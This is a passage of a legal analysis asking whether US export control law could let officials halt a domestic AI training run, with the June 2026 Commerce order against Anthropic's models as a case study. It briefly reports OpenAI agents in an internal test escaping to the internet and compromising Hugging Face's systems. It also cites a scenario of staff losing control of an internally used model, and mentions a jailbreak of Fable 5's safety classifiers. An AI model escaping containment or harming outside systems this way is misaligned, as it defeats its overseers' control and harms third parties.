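# The gap between export control law and the legal power to stop AI training at home

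## What an order to stop training would have to do

US export control law governs which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave the country or reach foreigners, and it gives federal officials wide powers over artificial intelligence (AI) at the border. Congress has passed no comparable statute for stopping a company from training an AI model inside the United States. An official who wanted to do that today would have to find the power in a law Congress wrote for another purpose.

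A training run is the computation that produces a model. Software passes data through the model, measures how far its output is from the target, and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, to reduce the error. It repeats this for weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips. Engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during the run so that they can resume after a fault. When the main run ends, they usually train the model further on smaller sets of examples or by rewarding good answers. Only a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, can pay for a run that produces a frontier model, one of the most capable general models of its time.

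### Four different orders

People who talk about "shutting down" an AI may have any of four orders in mind.

- A halt order tells a company to end a training run, or not to begin one.
- A release ban lets the company finish the model and use it internally, but not offer it to outsiders.
- A withdrawal order takes a model away from people who already use it. The company keeps the weights.
- A bar on foreign access forbids the company to let foreigners use the model. Americans may carry on.

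The government tried some of these measures in the summer of 2026. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*), so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, which was in effect a release ban. *The Law of Stop* (Perez 2026) attributes that delay to voluntary agreements rather than any legal duty. Neither measure required a company to stop training.

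That matters if the danger comes before release. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) imagine a company that uses an unreleased model for its own AI research. Progress speeds up roughly tenfold, the safety team asks for a pause, management refuses, and the staff gradually lose control of the system. A withdrawal order would not help because the model has no users, and a release ban would let the company continue development. Wasil and colleagues conclude that the government should halt further development and secure the weights within 48 hours of seeing the warning signs. They concede that this particular catastrophe is unlikely, but harm without a release has already happened. In July 2026, as Perez recounts, OpenAI agents in an internal test reached the open internet and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

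A credible threat of a release ban might still discourage training, since a company that cannot sell a model has less reason to pay to train it. The threat would do little to discourage a company that wants the model for its own research.

### The standard case

Suppose a US company with only US staff and owners is training a model on 100,000 of its own chips in its own data centre in Texas. The planned run requires 10^27 operations (single additions or multiplications). If each chip sustains 10^15 operations a second, the cluster performs 10^20 a second and the run takes 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. By day 60, a federal official has come to believe that the finished model would be dangerous. Nobody outside the company has used the model, and its weights have never left the building. To stop the run, the official would need a law that applies under these conditions.

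No real frontier developer looks quite like this. Rozenshtein describes foreign talent as key to AI development, and the big companies have foreign customers too. The case is artificial on purpose. With every foreign element gone, a power over exports or foreign dealings has nothing to take hold of, and any power that remains must reach training itself. Four variants each change one fact:

- Foreign staff: some of the engineers working on the run are foreign nationals without permanent residence.
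- Foreign investors: people or funds abroad hold some of the company's shares.
- Attempted theft: a foreign state is trying to steal the weights.
- Rented computing: the company owns no chips and rents them from a cloud provider.

Attempted theft is the variant most likely to mislead, because it involves the foreign threat that some emergency powers require, but halting the run would not protect the checkpoints already on the company's disks. Wasil and colleagues consider a theft of this kind and focus on prevention, such as a security lockdown of the data centre, because a government has few options once the weights have been stolen. If the computing is rented, a second company can also switch off the chips, so an official could give the order to that company instead.

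### Why the official needs a statute

A federal agency may do only what Congress has authorised by statute. It has no general power to prevent harm, and if it exceeds its authority, the affected company can sue.

The judge would start with the words of the statute. Since the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* in 2024, judges interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading. Under *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency also needs "clear congressional authorization" to decide a question of major economic or political significance. The Court ruled in that case against the Environmental Protection Agency, which had relied on a phrase about the "best system of emission reduction" to push electricity generation away from coal. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, have no doubt that this major questions doctrine would apply to a scheme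 of government approval for AI models. An order to stop one training run at one company is a smaller matter, and a court might treat it as one. But it would be awkward for the government to argue both that the model threatens the nation and that the question is not a major one.

If the agency lacked the power to issue the order, a court would set it aside, and could suspend it by injunction while the case went on. Even if the agency had the power, a court would strike down the order if it was "arbitrary and capricious", for instance because the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave reasons that its own evidence contradicts.

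After the Deepwater Horizon oil well blew out in 2010, the Interior Department stopped deepwater drilling for six months. Perez recounts that a district judge enjoined the moratorium, faulting the department for assuming that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. The department withdrew the moratorium and issued a new one with the same effect. The district judge held the department in contempt, but an appeals court reversed because the injunction covered only the original moratorium, not the department's power to issue another. An agency that has the legal power to issue an order can therefore correct its reasoning and try again, but better reasoning won't help an agency that lacks that power.

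Even an unlawful order may stop training for a while. Companies that depend on the government's goodwill tend to obey an order while their lawyers contest it, and a six-week pause would be more than a third as long as a 116-day training run.

### What a halt power must specify

If Congress wanted to give an agency this power, the statute would have to settle who may give the order, what conduct it stops, what evidence it requires, whom it binds, how long it lasts, and how it is reviewed. Perez asks similar questions about stopping AI systems already in operation, and uses the March 2019 grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX as one example of a stop order in a mature field. The table compares that order with the standard case.

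| Element | Grounding of the 737 MAX | Halting the Texas run |
|---|---|---|
| Who may order | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), under its emergency powers | An official whom Congress would have to name |
| What conduct | Flying two named types of aircraft | The main run, and perhaps later training, testing and internal use |
| On what evidence | Two crashes, before any finding of cause | Test results and logs in the company's hands |
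| Against whom | US airlines, and anyone flying those types in US territory | The developer, or a cloud provider if it rents its chips |
| For how long | No end date; each aircraft could return after required repairs | A fixed term, or until the company meets a stated condition |
| What review | Petition to a federal court of appeals | A route to court fast enough to matter within a 116-day run |

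The comparison with aviation makes AI law look stronger than it is, because no US agency certifies AI models. The FAA already certifies every type of airliner, so it had engineers who knew the aircraft and a procedure for approving the repair.

The conduct that the order forbids is hard to define. If the order covers only the main run, the company still has the checkpoints from day 60 and can keep improving them by other means. The Federal Trade Commission faced a similar problem with Everalbum, a photo company that trained a face-recognition model on pictures it had collected without proper consent. Stopping the collection would have left Everalbum with the model, so the Commission ordered it to delete the model as well. Perez notes that outsiders cannot easily confirm that a company has deleted a model, and that the Commission had to rely on Everalbum's sworn statement. A halt order would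 need to require the company to delete the saved weights, lock them away or leave them untouched.

An order to stop training would also need evidence. A crash is public, but a training run on day 60 has produced no accidents or complaints, and almost everything known about the model comes from the developer's own staff. When Wasil and colleagues wrote in 2024, companies gave government testers access only voluntarily, and the paper recommended resident inspectors and regular interviews with employees. In September 2026, Perez reports, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in the companies, and the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI backed the idea the same day. Invited evaluators can raise an alarm, but a power to halt training that depends on invitations would be weakest against a company that refuses to let evaluators in.

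An order to stop training would have to come quickly. Mark and Scher describe the ordinary process for a significant federal rule: up to 90 days of White House review, 30 to 60 days of public comment, then up to 90 days of further review. That is up to 240 days, about twice the length of the Texas run, not counting drafting time. An order to a single company would not have to go through this process, but general criteria for when to issue such orders probably would, unless Congress waived it or the agency could show good cause for skipping it. The criteria would therefore have to be in place before the emergency.

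### Executive Order 14409

President Trump declined to claim a power of this kind in Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026 and published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 instructs officials to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and to use them to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Officials must also design a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model still under development qualifies, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new AI models.

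Section 3(c) has less legal effect than it may seem to. An executive order is an instruction from the President to executive officials, not a statute, as the Institute for Law & AI points out in a commentary on another such order. This order could not have created a licensing power over private companies even if the President had wanted one. Section 3(c) also does not forbid licensing under other laws, because section 5(a) leaves every agency's existing legal authority unchanged. The Commerce Department took action against Anthropic ten days after the signing, which Insurance Journal (2026) reported as coming despite the June order. The action is easier to reconcile with the order's text than with its spirit, because the department invoked national-security authorities that the order had left alone.

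In July the Congressional Research Service warned, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the voluntary framework would have gaps in coverage if major developers declined to take part. The government then missed the order's August 1 deadline, as the law firm Spencer Fane noted in *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026). By mid-October officials had still not published the framework, though Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was already calling it a de facto licensing system. Perhaps companies will come to treat it as one, but the Texas company could ignore the framework and finish its run without breaking any rule in Executive Order 14409.

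### The finding that opened the debate

The fullest early survey of the older statutes is *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a July 2024 memo from the Institute for Law & AI. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) reviewed eleven groups of federal powers, from defence production to copyright, to see whether the government could use them to track and license AI hardware and the creation and spread of frontier models. Their short answer was "no", because although existing law might supply parts of such a system, the whole would almost certainly need new legislation.

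Writers with different views on restraining AI have found similar gaps in the US government's legal power to do so. *Would It Even Be Constitutional to Pause AI?* (Rinehart, 2024), which is sceptical of calls for a pause, found no clear provision in the Defense Production Act or the President's emergency powers for stopping a domestic system. Mark and Scher (2025), who want the government to be able to restrain dangerous AI, found that no agency had authority to impose "upstream restrictions" on frontier models. In October 2026, Perez found no AI-specific US legal instrument that grants the power to halt a system in operation.

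This does not quite settle the Texas case. Bullock and colleagues were asking about a comprehensive licensing regime. Stopping one run at one company takes far less, so a power too narrow to license an industry might still be enough for a single order. They also deliberately included long shots and did not estimate how likely any of them was to succeed in court. One of their suggestions comes close to a halt order. Under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on production for national defence, the government might order a company to put other work ahead of a dangerous model. They called that use unprecedentedly aggressive and thought it unlikely. They ranked the Act first and export controls second. Whether export controls can apply to the Texas company depends on what the law counts as an export.

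## What counts as an export under US law

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) is the main US statute on exports of goods and technology with both civil and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, implements it through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover items such as advanced chips, encryption software and machine tools. Most ECRA powers apply only to an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer. The exception is a set of controls on certain activities of US persons, such as helping a foreign weapons programme.

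### The controlled acts

Congress defined the three acts in section 4801 of title 50 of the U.S. Code. Each involves an "item", meaning "a commodity, software, or technology". Technology includes written or spoken information "necessary for the development, production, or use" of an item, so both a crate of chips and an engineer's explanation can count as items. The table splits exports in two because the definition of "export" has two branches.

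| Act | Operative words | In the Texas run |
|---|---|---|
| Export across the border | "shipment or transmission of the item out of the United States" | The weights stay on disks in the building |
| Export inside the country (a "deemed export") | "release or transfer of technology or source code" to "a foreign person in the United States" | All the staff are US persons |
| Reexport | Shipment "from a foreign country to another foreign country", or release of technology or source code to a foreign person outside the United States | Nothing is abroad, and nobody abroad receives anything |
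| In-country transfer | "a change in the end-use or end user" of an item "within the same foreign country" | The item is in Texas |

Nothing the company does during the run changes these answers. It loads data, runs the computation and saves checkpoints to its own disks, none of which is an export. Sending a backup of the weights to Guam would not be an export either, because ECRA counts US territories as part of the United States. If the company bought chips made in Taiwan, bringing them to Texas was an import.

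"In-country transfer" is the term most likely to mislead, because it covers only changes of end use or end user within a *foreign* country. If the company starts using the unfinished model for its own AI research on day 60, the end use changes inside the United States, so the definition does not apply. Congress wrote the rule for goods that have already left the country, to prevent a permitted buyer abroad from passing a chip to a forbidden one. BIS used the concept this way in a new rule in November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a foreign data centre may need a licence before it switches US chips from permitted customers to large-scale work for Chinese companies.

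Of the four variants, only employing foreign staff clearly changes the result, because telling a foreign engineer how the system works can be an export even if nothing leaves the building. A company incorporated in the United States does not become a foreign person by having foreign investors, although emailing technical files to an investor in another country would be an export. If a foreign state stole the weights by copying them to a server abroad, the thief would have sent them out of the country. That might be a crime, but it would give BIS no power over the training. A Texas cloud provider that rents chips to a Texas company sends nothing abroad.

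### How BIS imposes a control

The US usually controls exports through the Commerce Control List, where each entry describes a kind of item and the reasons for controlling it. Those reasons and the destination determine whether an exporter needs a licence. An item that is not on the list can still need one. Cremean (2025) explains in *AI Export Controls* that US-origin items remain subject to rules based on what the buyer will do with them (end-use controls) and who the buyer is (end-user controls).

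BIS can also notify a single company by letter that it needs a licence for particular exports. These "is-informed" letters take effect at once, without public rulemaking. In August 2022 BIS used such letters to stop Nvidia from selling its A100 and H100 chips to China without a licence, weeks before it published general rules.

Section 4817 of title 50 of the U.S. Code adds a way to control new technology. It requires an interagency process, with a period for public comment, to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. Officials must consider how the technology is developing abroad, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would limit its spread. Cremean argues that, judged by these factors, controls on AI software would have limited effect. Once the process has identified a technology, the Commerce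 Department can impose interim controls, including by letter. Under section 4817(b)(4), Commerce need not require a licence for some transactions, such as certain sales of finished products that a company generally offers to its customers.

All these methods impose a licence requirement on an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer. An export is still needed under section 4812(c) of the U.S. Code, which a government lawyer might cite for broader power. It tells the President to impose controls "without regard to the nature of the underlying transaction", which means that an export still counts as one when it takes place inside a joint venture or between two branches of one company. Section 4813 also allows other actions necessary to carry out the law, but stopping a domestic computation doesn't carry out any part of a law about exports.

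Suppose BIS sent the Texas company an is-informed letter on day 60, requiring a licence for any export of the model. The company would have to keep the weights in the country and away from foreign persons. It was already doing that, so it could obey the letter and still finish the run on day 116.

### Fast rules and narrow court review

BIS can make rules faster than most agencies. Section 4821 of title 50 exempts its work under ECRA from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the duty to take public comments before making a rule and the usual right to challenge a rule in court. BIS filed its November 2026 rule on a Monday, and the rule took effect that Thursday, with 60 days for comments afterwards.

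The Congressional Review Act requires agencies to send new rules to both houses of Congress, which can reject them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, decided in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that a press release announcing that BIS would not enforce a rule was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted. A letter to one named company would probably be exempt, since the Act excludes rules of "particular applicability".

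A company that receives a letter cannot bring the ordinary claim that BIS acted arbitrarily, the kind of claim that defeated the first drilling moratorium in 2010. It can still argue that BIS violated the Constitution or exceeded its statutory powers, and it can defend itself if BIS seeks a penalty. The statutory claim is hard to win. In *Changji Esquel v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company argued that ECRA did not allow BIS to restrict exports to it over alleged forced labour. The federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the restriction. It required the company to show that BIS had plainly exceeded its powers and had broken a specific, clear and mandatory prohibition in the statute.

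That test could be hard for the Texas company to meet, because ECRA does not expressly forbid BIS to stop a training run. The company would reply that BIS has only the powers Congress gave it, and that BIS disregards the statute's definitions if it issues an order involving no export, reexport or transfer. The company ought to win, but that would take time, and few executives would ignore the order in the meantime, because a wilful violation of ECRA can carry up to 20 years in prison. The exemption therefore gives BIS no new power over training, but it makes an unlawful order easier to sustain for a while.

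### Weights, running models and outputs

US law does not fully settle whether an AI model is an "item." The weights are the easiest part to classify. They are information needed to run the model, so if the model is software, they are necessary for the "use" of an item and fit the definition of technology.

The model as a whole is harder to classify. When Commerce restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, its letter named the models themselves. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this novel and notes that the letter did not identify any item that the models were necessary to develop, produce or use. The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996 and was not written with today's AI in mind.

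A model's output can itself be an item under export law. If a model gives a user abroad working instructions for making a controlled machine part, those instructions may be controlled technology, whether an engineer or a computer wrote them. This is a reason to control particular answers, but it does little to establish the legal status of the system that produced them.

Even if the government won every one of these arguments, the Texas run would still involve no export, because the checkpoint from day 60 may well be an item but it is not sent anywhere.

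### The AI Diffusion Rule

For a time, the control list had an entry for model weights. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It created entry 4E091 (the E stands for technology), which covered the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. According to a summary on JD Supra, the licence requirement was worldwide.

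The Texas cluster performs 10^20 operations a second, so it would pass that threshold after 10^6 seconds, on day 12. From then on, the company would hold controlled technology and would need a licence to send the weights abroad, but not to continue training.

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Days before that date, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Commentators disagree about whether the rule was rescinded then, partly because Commerce's wording was inconsistent. GAO found that Commerce wrote on the web page of its press release that it had "announced" a rescission, but in the PDF that it had "initiated" one. Commerce later told GAO that it had only begun the process and that the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. GAO agreed in May 2026 that the rule was still legally in effect, although nobody was enforcing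 it.

Entry 4E091 was still in the regulations in June 2026, when Commerce restricted Anthropic's models on other grounds. BIS removed it, along with most of the rest of the rule, on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster reports that some related chip provisions remain. BIS could still control weights by issuing a letter or adding a new entry.

### Whether remote use is an export

Most people use an AI model without receiving its weights. They send a question over the internet, and the model runs in a data centre and returns an answer. For years BIS treated this kind of arrangement as a service rather than an export of the software.

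BIS (2009) first took that view in a letter to a company asking about cloud computing. It said that providing computational capacity was not subject to the EAR because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". Sending the customer controlled software or manuals would be subject to the EAR. In 2011 BIS concluded that providers employing foreign technicians were not "deemed exporters" of their customers' data, according to Nixon Peabody (2011). The firm noted that the opinions covered a limited range of situations and left customers responsible for compliance. A third opinion, *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), considered foreigners who use a program on a US server without downloading it. BIS found "no export of software", but added that there might be an export of technology.

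The third opinion fits a chatbot most closely, and its reservation about technology leaves open the argument about outputs. But these opinions are BIS's advice on particular facts, and BIS can change its position. It appeared to do so in June 2026, when Commerce treated remote access to Anthropic's models as requiring an export licence. Mayer Brown notes that all three opinions were still on the BIS website at the time.

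Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend ECRA so that BIS could regulate remote access alongside exports, reexports and transfers. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). The new power would cover remote use of an item that "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, a phrase quoted in Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a Senate version in December 2025. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from a think tank that supports the idea, criticizes the Senate text for defining cloud services too narrowly. The House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, and Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?*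 (2026) described the legislation on July 30 as still moving through Congress.

Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this authority today. This reading is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators also pass bills to confirm powers an agency may already have.

BIS's November 2026 rule deals with part of the problem without waiting for Congress. It requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go into a data centre that provides large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule regulates the movement of the chips, so BIS did not have to call remote use an export. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the rule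 narrows the old opinions without entirely overturning them. BIS (2026) describes the rule's target as data centres "in third countries".

These disputes matter a great deal to a company with a product on the market. But even if Congress passed the bill and the courts accepted that every foreign query to a US model is an export, nothing would change for the Texas company on day 60, because its model has no users.

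### Whether an export control could deter training

An official who accepts all this might still hope to stop the run indirectly, by warning the company that BIS would refuse every licence for the finished model. Like the threat of a release ban, this warning might persuade the company that the model was not worth finishing. The threat has looked more serious since June 2026, when a bar on foreign access caused Anthropic to lose its American users as well.

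As a rough estimate, suppose each chip costs $2 an hour to run. The cluster then costs $4.8 million a day, and the whole run costs about $556 million. Before the run starts, a threat works if it pushes the model's expected value below $556 million. By day 60, the company has spent $288 million and needs only $268 million more, so it should finish the model if US sales and its own use are worth more than that. The threat weakens as the run goes on, and the official in the standard case learns of the danger only halfway through.

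BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* did address training in one respect. It added a "red flag", a warning sign that exporters must investigate, for cloud providers that help train a model with 4E091 weights for customers headquartered in certain foreign countries. The concern was that the customer would move the weights to its home country. A provider whose US customer planned no export would have had nothing to investigate.

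Pressure would work better on real developers, which already have foreign business to lose. BIS could hint that licences for today's model depend on a pause in training the next one, and some companies would agree. They could object by citing section 4811, which allows export controls "only to the extent necessary" for national security or foreign policy and makes American leadership in technology a goal of the law. But section 4811 is a general statement of policy, which is weak ground for a lawsuit under the narrow court review that ECRA leaves, so a company might well give in.

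It would be giving in to a bargain, though, and the Texas company has no foreign business to bargain over. If it refuses to stop training, it has broken no export rule, so BIS has nothing to penalise.

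## The June 2026 export order against Anthropic

In June 2026, the Commerce Department used its export powers to restrict access to a frontier model for the first time. Within hours, the model was unavailable to all users worldwide, including Americans. No other federal order has come closer to shutting down a frontier model, which makes this one a useful test of whether export powers could also stop a training run.

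### Eighteen days offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 was available to the public and had classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests.

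Researchers at Amazon found a way around those safeguards (a "jailbreak"), and the government learned of their report. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, whether they were abroad, in the United States or on its own staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the order gave no details of the security concern. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer running a script that queried Fable 5 about once a minute, lost access at 9:59 p.m.

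Anthropic's technical staff then met officials almost daily. On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the restriction on Mythos 5 for approved organisations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed under the original order, as reported in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

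The withdrawal was conditional on Anthropic's promises to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to consider "reimposing a license requirement" if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane, whose lawyers had sued over the order on behalf of a customer, objected that Lutnick had set no criteria for reimposing the requirement and had promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

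### The letter and its two legal grounds

Commerce's June 12 letter was one of BIS's is-informed letters. The department did not publish it, but Bloomberg did four days later. *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), News Times' reprint of Bloomberg's report, quotes the operative sentence, which required Anthropic to apply for a licence before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located".

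The letter applied to four acts, which HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026) lists with their section numbers in the EAR:

- sending or taking the model out of the United States (section 734.13(a)(1));
- sending or taking it from one foreign country to another (section 734.14(a)(1));
- retransferring it within a single foreign country (section 734.16);
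- releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States.

The requirement would last until BIS revised or rescinded it. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for any breach.

Lutnick cited two sources of authority. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power (Freifeld and Shepardson, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). The second, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military-intelligence users, or serve military-intelligence purposes, in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

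### Objections to the legal grounds

On June 18 four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter asking whether Commerce had followed the identification process that section 4817 requires before treating the models as an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that BIS does not necessarily consult other departments about is-informed letters as it does about licence applications. That may be true of the letters, but it does not explain how these models became an identified technology.

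The letter also left the controlled item unclear, because it named the models without connecting them to any other controlled item. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, suggested that a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone carry out a cyberattack. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, finds little support for that theory in the letter, which did not mention outputs. The essay also rules out the control-list entry for weights, which it treats as rescinded. The entry was still in force, but it would have done little to justify cutting off ordinary users, who never receive the weights.

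A second objection concerns those users. For people in the United States, the letter relied on the idea that letting a foreigner use a model "releases" it to them. The Harvard essay cites a 2016 BIS rule under which seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access to technology. A Fable user never sees the model's architecture, source code or weights.

Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation, which means asking a model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Repeated access can therefore transfer some of what a model can do, and Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of distillation. The essay compares this to ordinary software. Engineers can, with a lot of work, reconstruct human-readable source code from object code, the version that a computer runs, yet the EAR's deemed-export rule expressly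 excludes object code. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chatbot session a controlled release when the possibility of reconstruction doesn't make object code one.

The Harvard essay also raises an exception in the EAR for widely disseminated software. This could weaken Commerce's case on Fable 5, because either using the model counts as receiving it, in which case Anthropic had already given it to the general public, or it doesn't, and there was no release to control. The exception would help much less with Mythos 5, which only selected partners had.

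The third objection is that a rule about military intelligence in a few countries became a worldwide ban that applied as much to a Canadian paralegal as to a Russian officer. Mayer Brown, whose lead author Thea Kendler formerly ran export administration at BIS, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce factual grounds to worry about foreign military intelligence. But the firm calls a licence requirement for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose, "without precedent". Commerce could reply that users in friendly countries might pass on what they obtain, and section 744.22(b) does mention diversion. That might justify controls on some third countries, but it is a weak reason for requiring a licence for all of them. Section 4817 is a better basis for the worldwide reach because it has no such list of countries, but relying on it brings back the problem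 of the missing identification process.

On June 15, Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" but thought a ban on all foreign access would need a preventive justification, namely that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to block dangerous answers. Mayer Brown's later analysis is justifiably more sceptical, because the published text contained no theory about outputs and no explanation of how remote use became a release. The order's legal basis was strongest for keeping foreign employees away from the weights and much weaker for cutting off chatbot users.

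### The dispute over the facts

Rozenshtein summarises the government's version of events, as given by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. In Sacks's account, a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, demonstrated the jailbreak. Officials then asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". In July Kessler testified that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model.

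Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was. On June 12 it said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the demonstration it had reviewed found a small number of minor, known software flaws. According to the June 30 account, Fable 5 had also written code in one case showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic ran the same exercise on eight other models, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight could produce the same demonstration.

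If those tests are right, the order did little to hinder attackers, who could have used another model. But the tests are Anthropic's own, and the company had an obvious interest in the result. Anthropic also reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, had found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. That finding supports Anthropic's case but does not settle whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything new.

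The government may have been less worried about the flaws in Amazon's report than about what a broader jailbreak would expose, since Fable and Mythos ran on the same model and Mythos had lighter safeguards. Anthropic said no tester had found such a jailbreak, but it expected that someone eventually would. This is a reasonable argument for caution, but it also applies to other companies' models, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict those with comparable abilities.

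A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. If so, officials changed their minds within three days. The administration had already put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. None of this proves the order was retaliation, but it makes the lack of stated criteria harder to excuse.

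### *Legion LegalTech v. United States*

The court challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a start-up that makes litigation software and has employees in Canada. Legion had built its platform on Fable 5. It sued in the federal district court in Washington on June 23 (No. 1:26-cv-02225). Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and said it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026).

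Legion's main claim was that the order exceeded Commerce's powers under ECRA. It also relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a separate law on foreign dealings during declared emergencies, which bars controls on "informational materials". Legion argued that Fable 5 and its answers were such materials. This argument had an obvious weakness, because Lutnick had not cited the emergency law. The ECRA claim was stronger, but Legion would still have faced the narrow court review that protects BIS.

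Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, and Legion then dropped the case, which left the order's legality undecided (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). Commerce has not disowned its legal theory. At the July hearing, Kessler warned that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model whose developer ignores the voluntary process in the June executive order, S&P Global reported.

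### The same letter in Texas

The order did not stop Anthropic from training. None of the four acts in the letter was training, the company kept the weights, and its other models stayed available. While the order was in force, Anthropic worked closely with the government and trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. A classifier is far smaller than a frontier model, but the letter did not restrict training of any size.

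If Lutnick sent the same letter to the Texas company on day 60, naming its unfinished model instead of Fable and Mythos, the company could obey it and keep training. It could do the same under any export licence requirement.

The Texas company would also avoid the loss of American users, the side effect that made the June order so powerful. It has no users to sort, and it can establish the status of its few hundred or few thousand employees from its own records. Its difficulties would begin after day 116, if it wanted to sell the model to the public. The letter could then work much like a release ban until the company could reliably verify its customers.

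If a foreign intelligence service were trying to steal the weights, the risk of diversion under section 744.22(b) would be real, and Commerce would have a better reason to send the letter. But the letter would be no more useful, because the company would still need a licence only for exports it did not intend to make, and the thieves would ignore the requirement.

Lutnick could instead rewrite the letter to require a licence for any further training. Neither of the provisions cited in June would support that, because both are about exports, reexports and in-country transfers. In June, Commerce could at least argue that what foreigners were getting from the model amounted to a release, but on day 60 in Texas no foreigner is getting anything. The company would have a much stronger case than Legion had, if it was willing to keep training under threat of prosecution while a court decided.

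If some of the engineers were foreign nationals, however, the original letter would bar the company from giving them access to the model without a licence, as it did with Anthropic's foreign staff. The run might then have to continue without them.

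## Sharing technology with foreign staff in the United States

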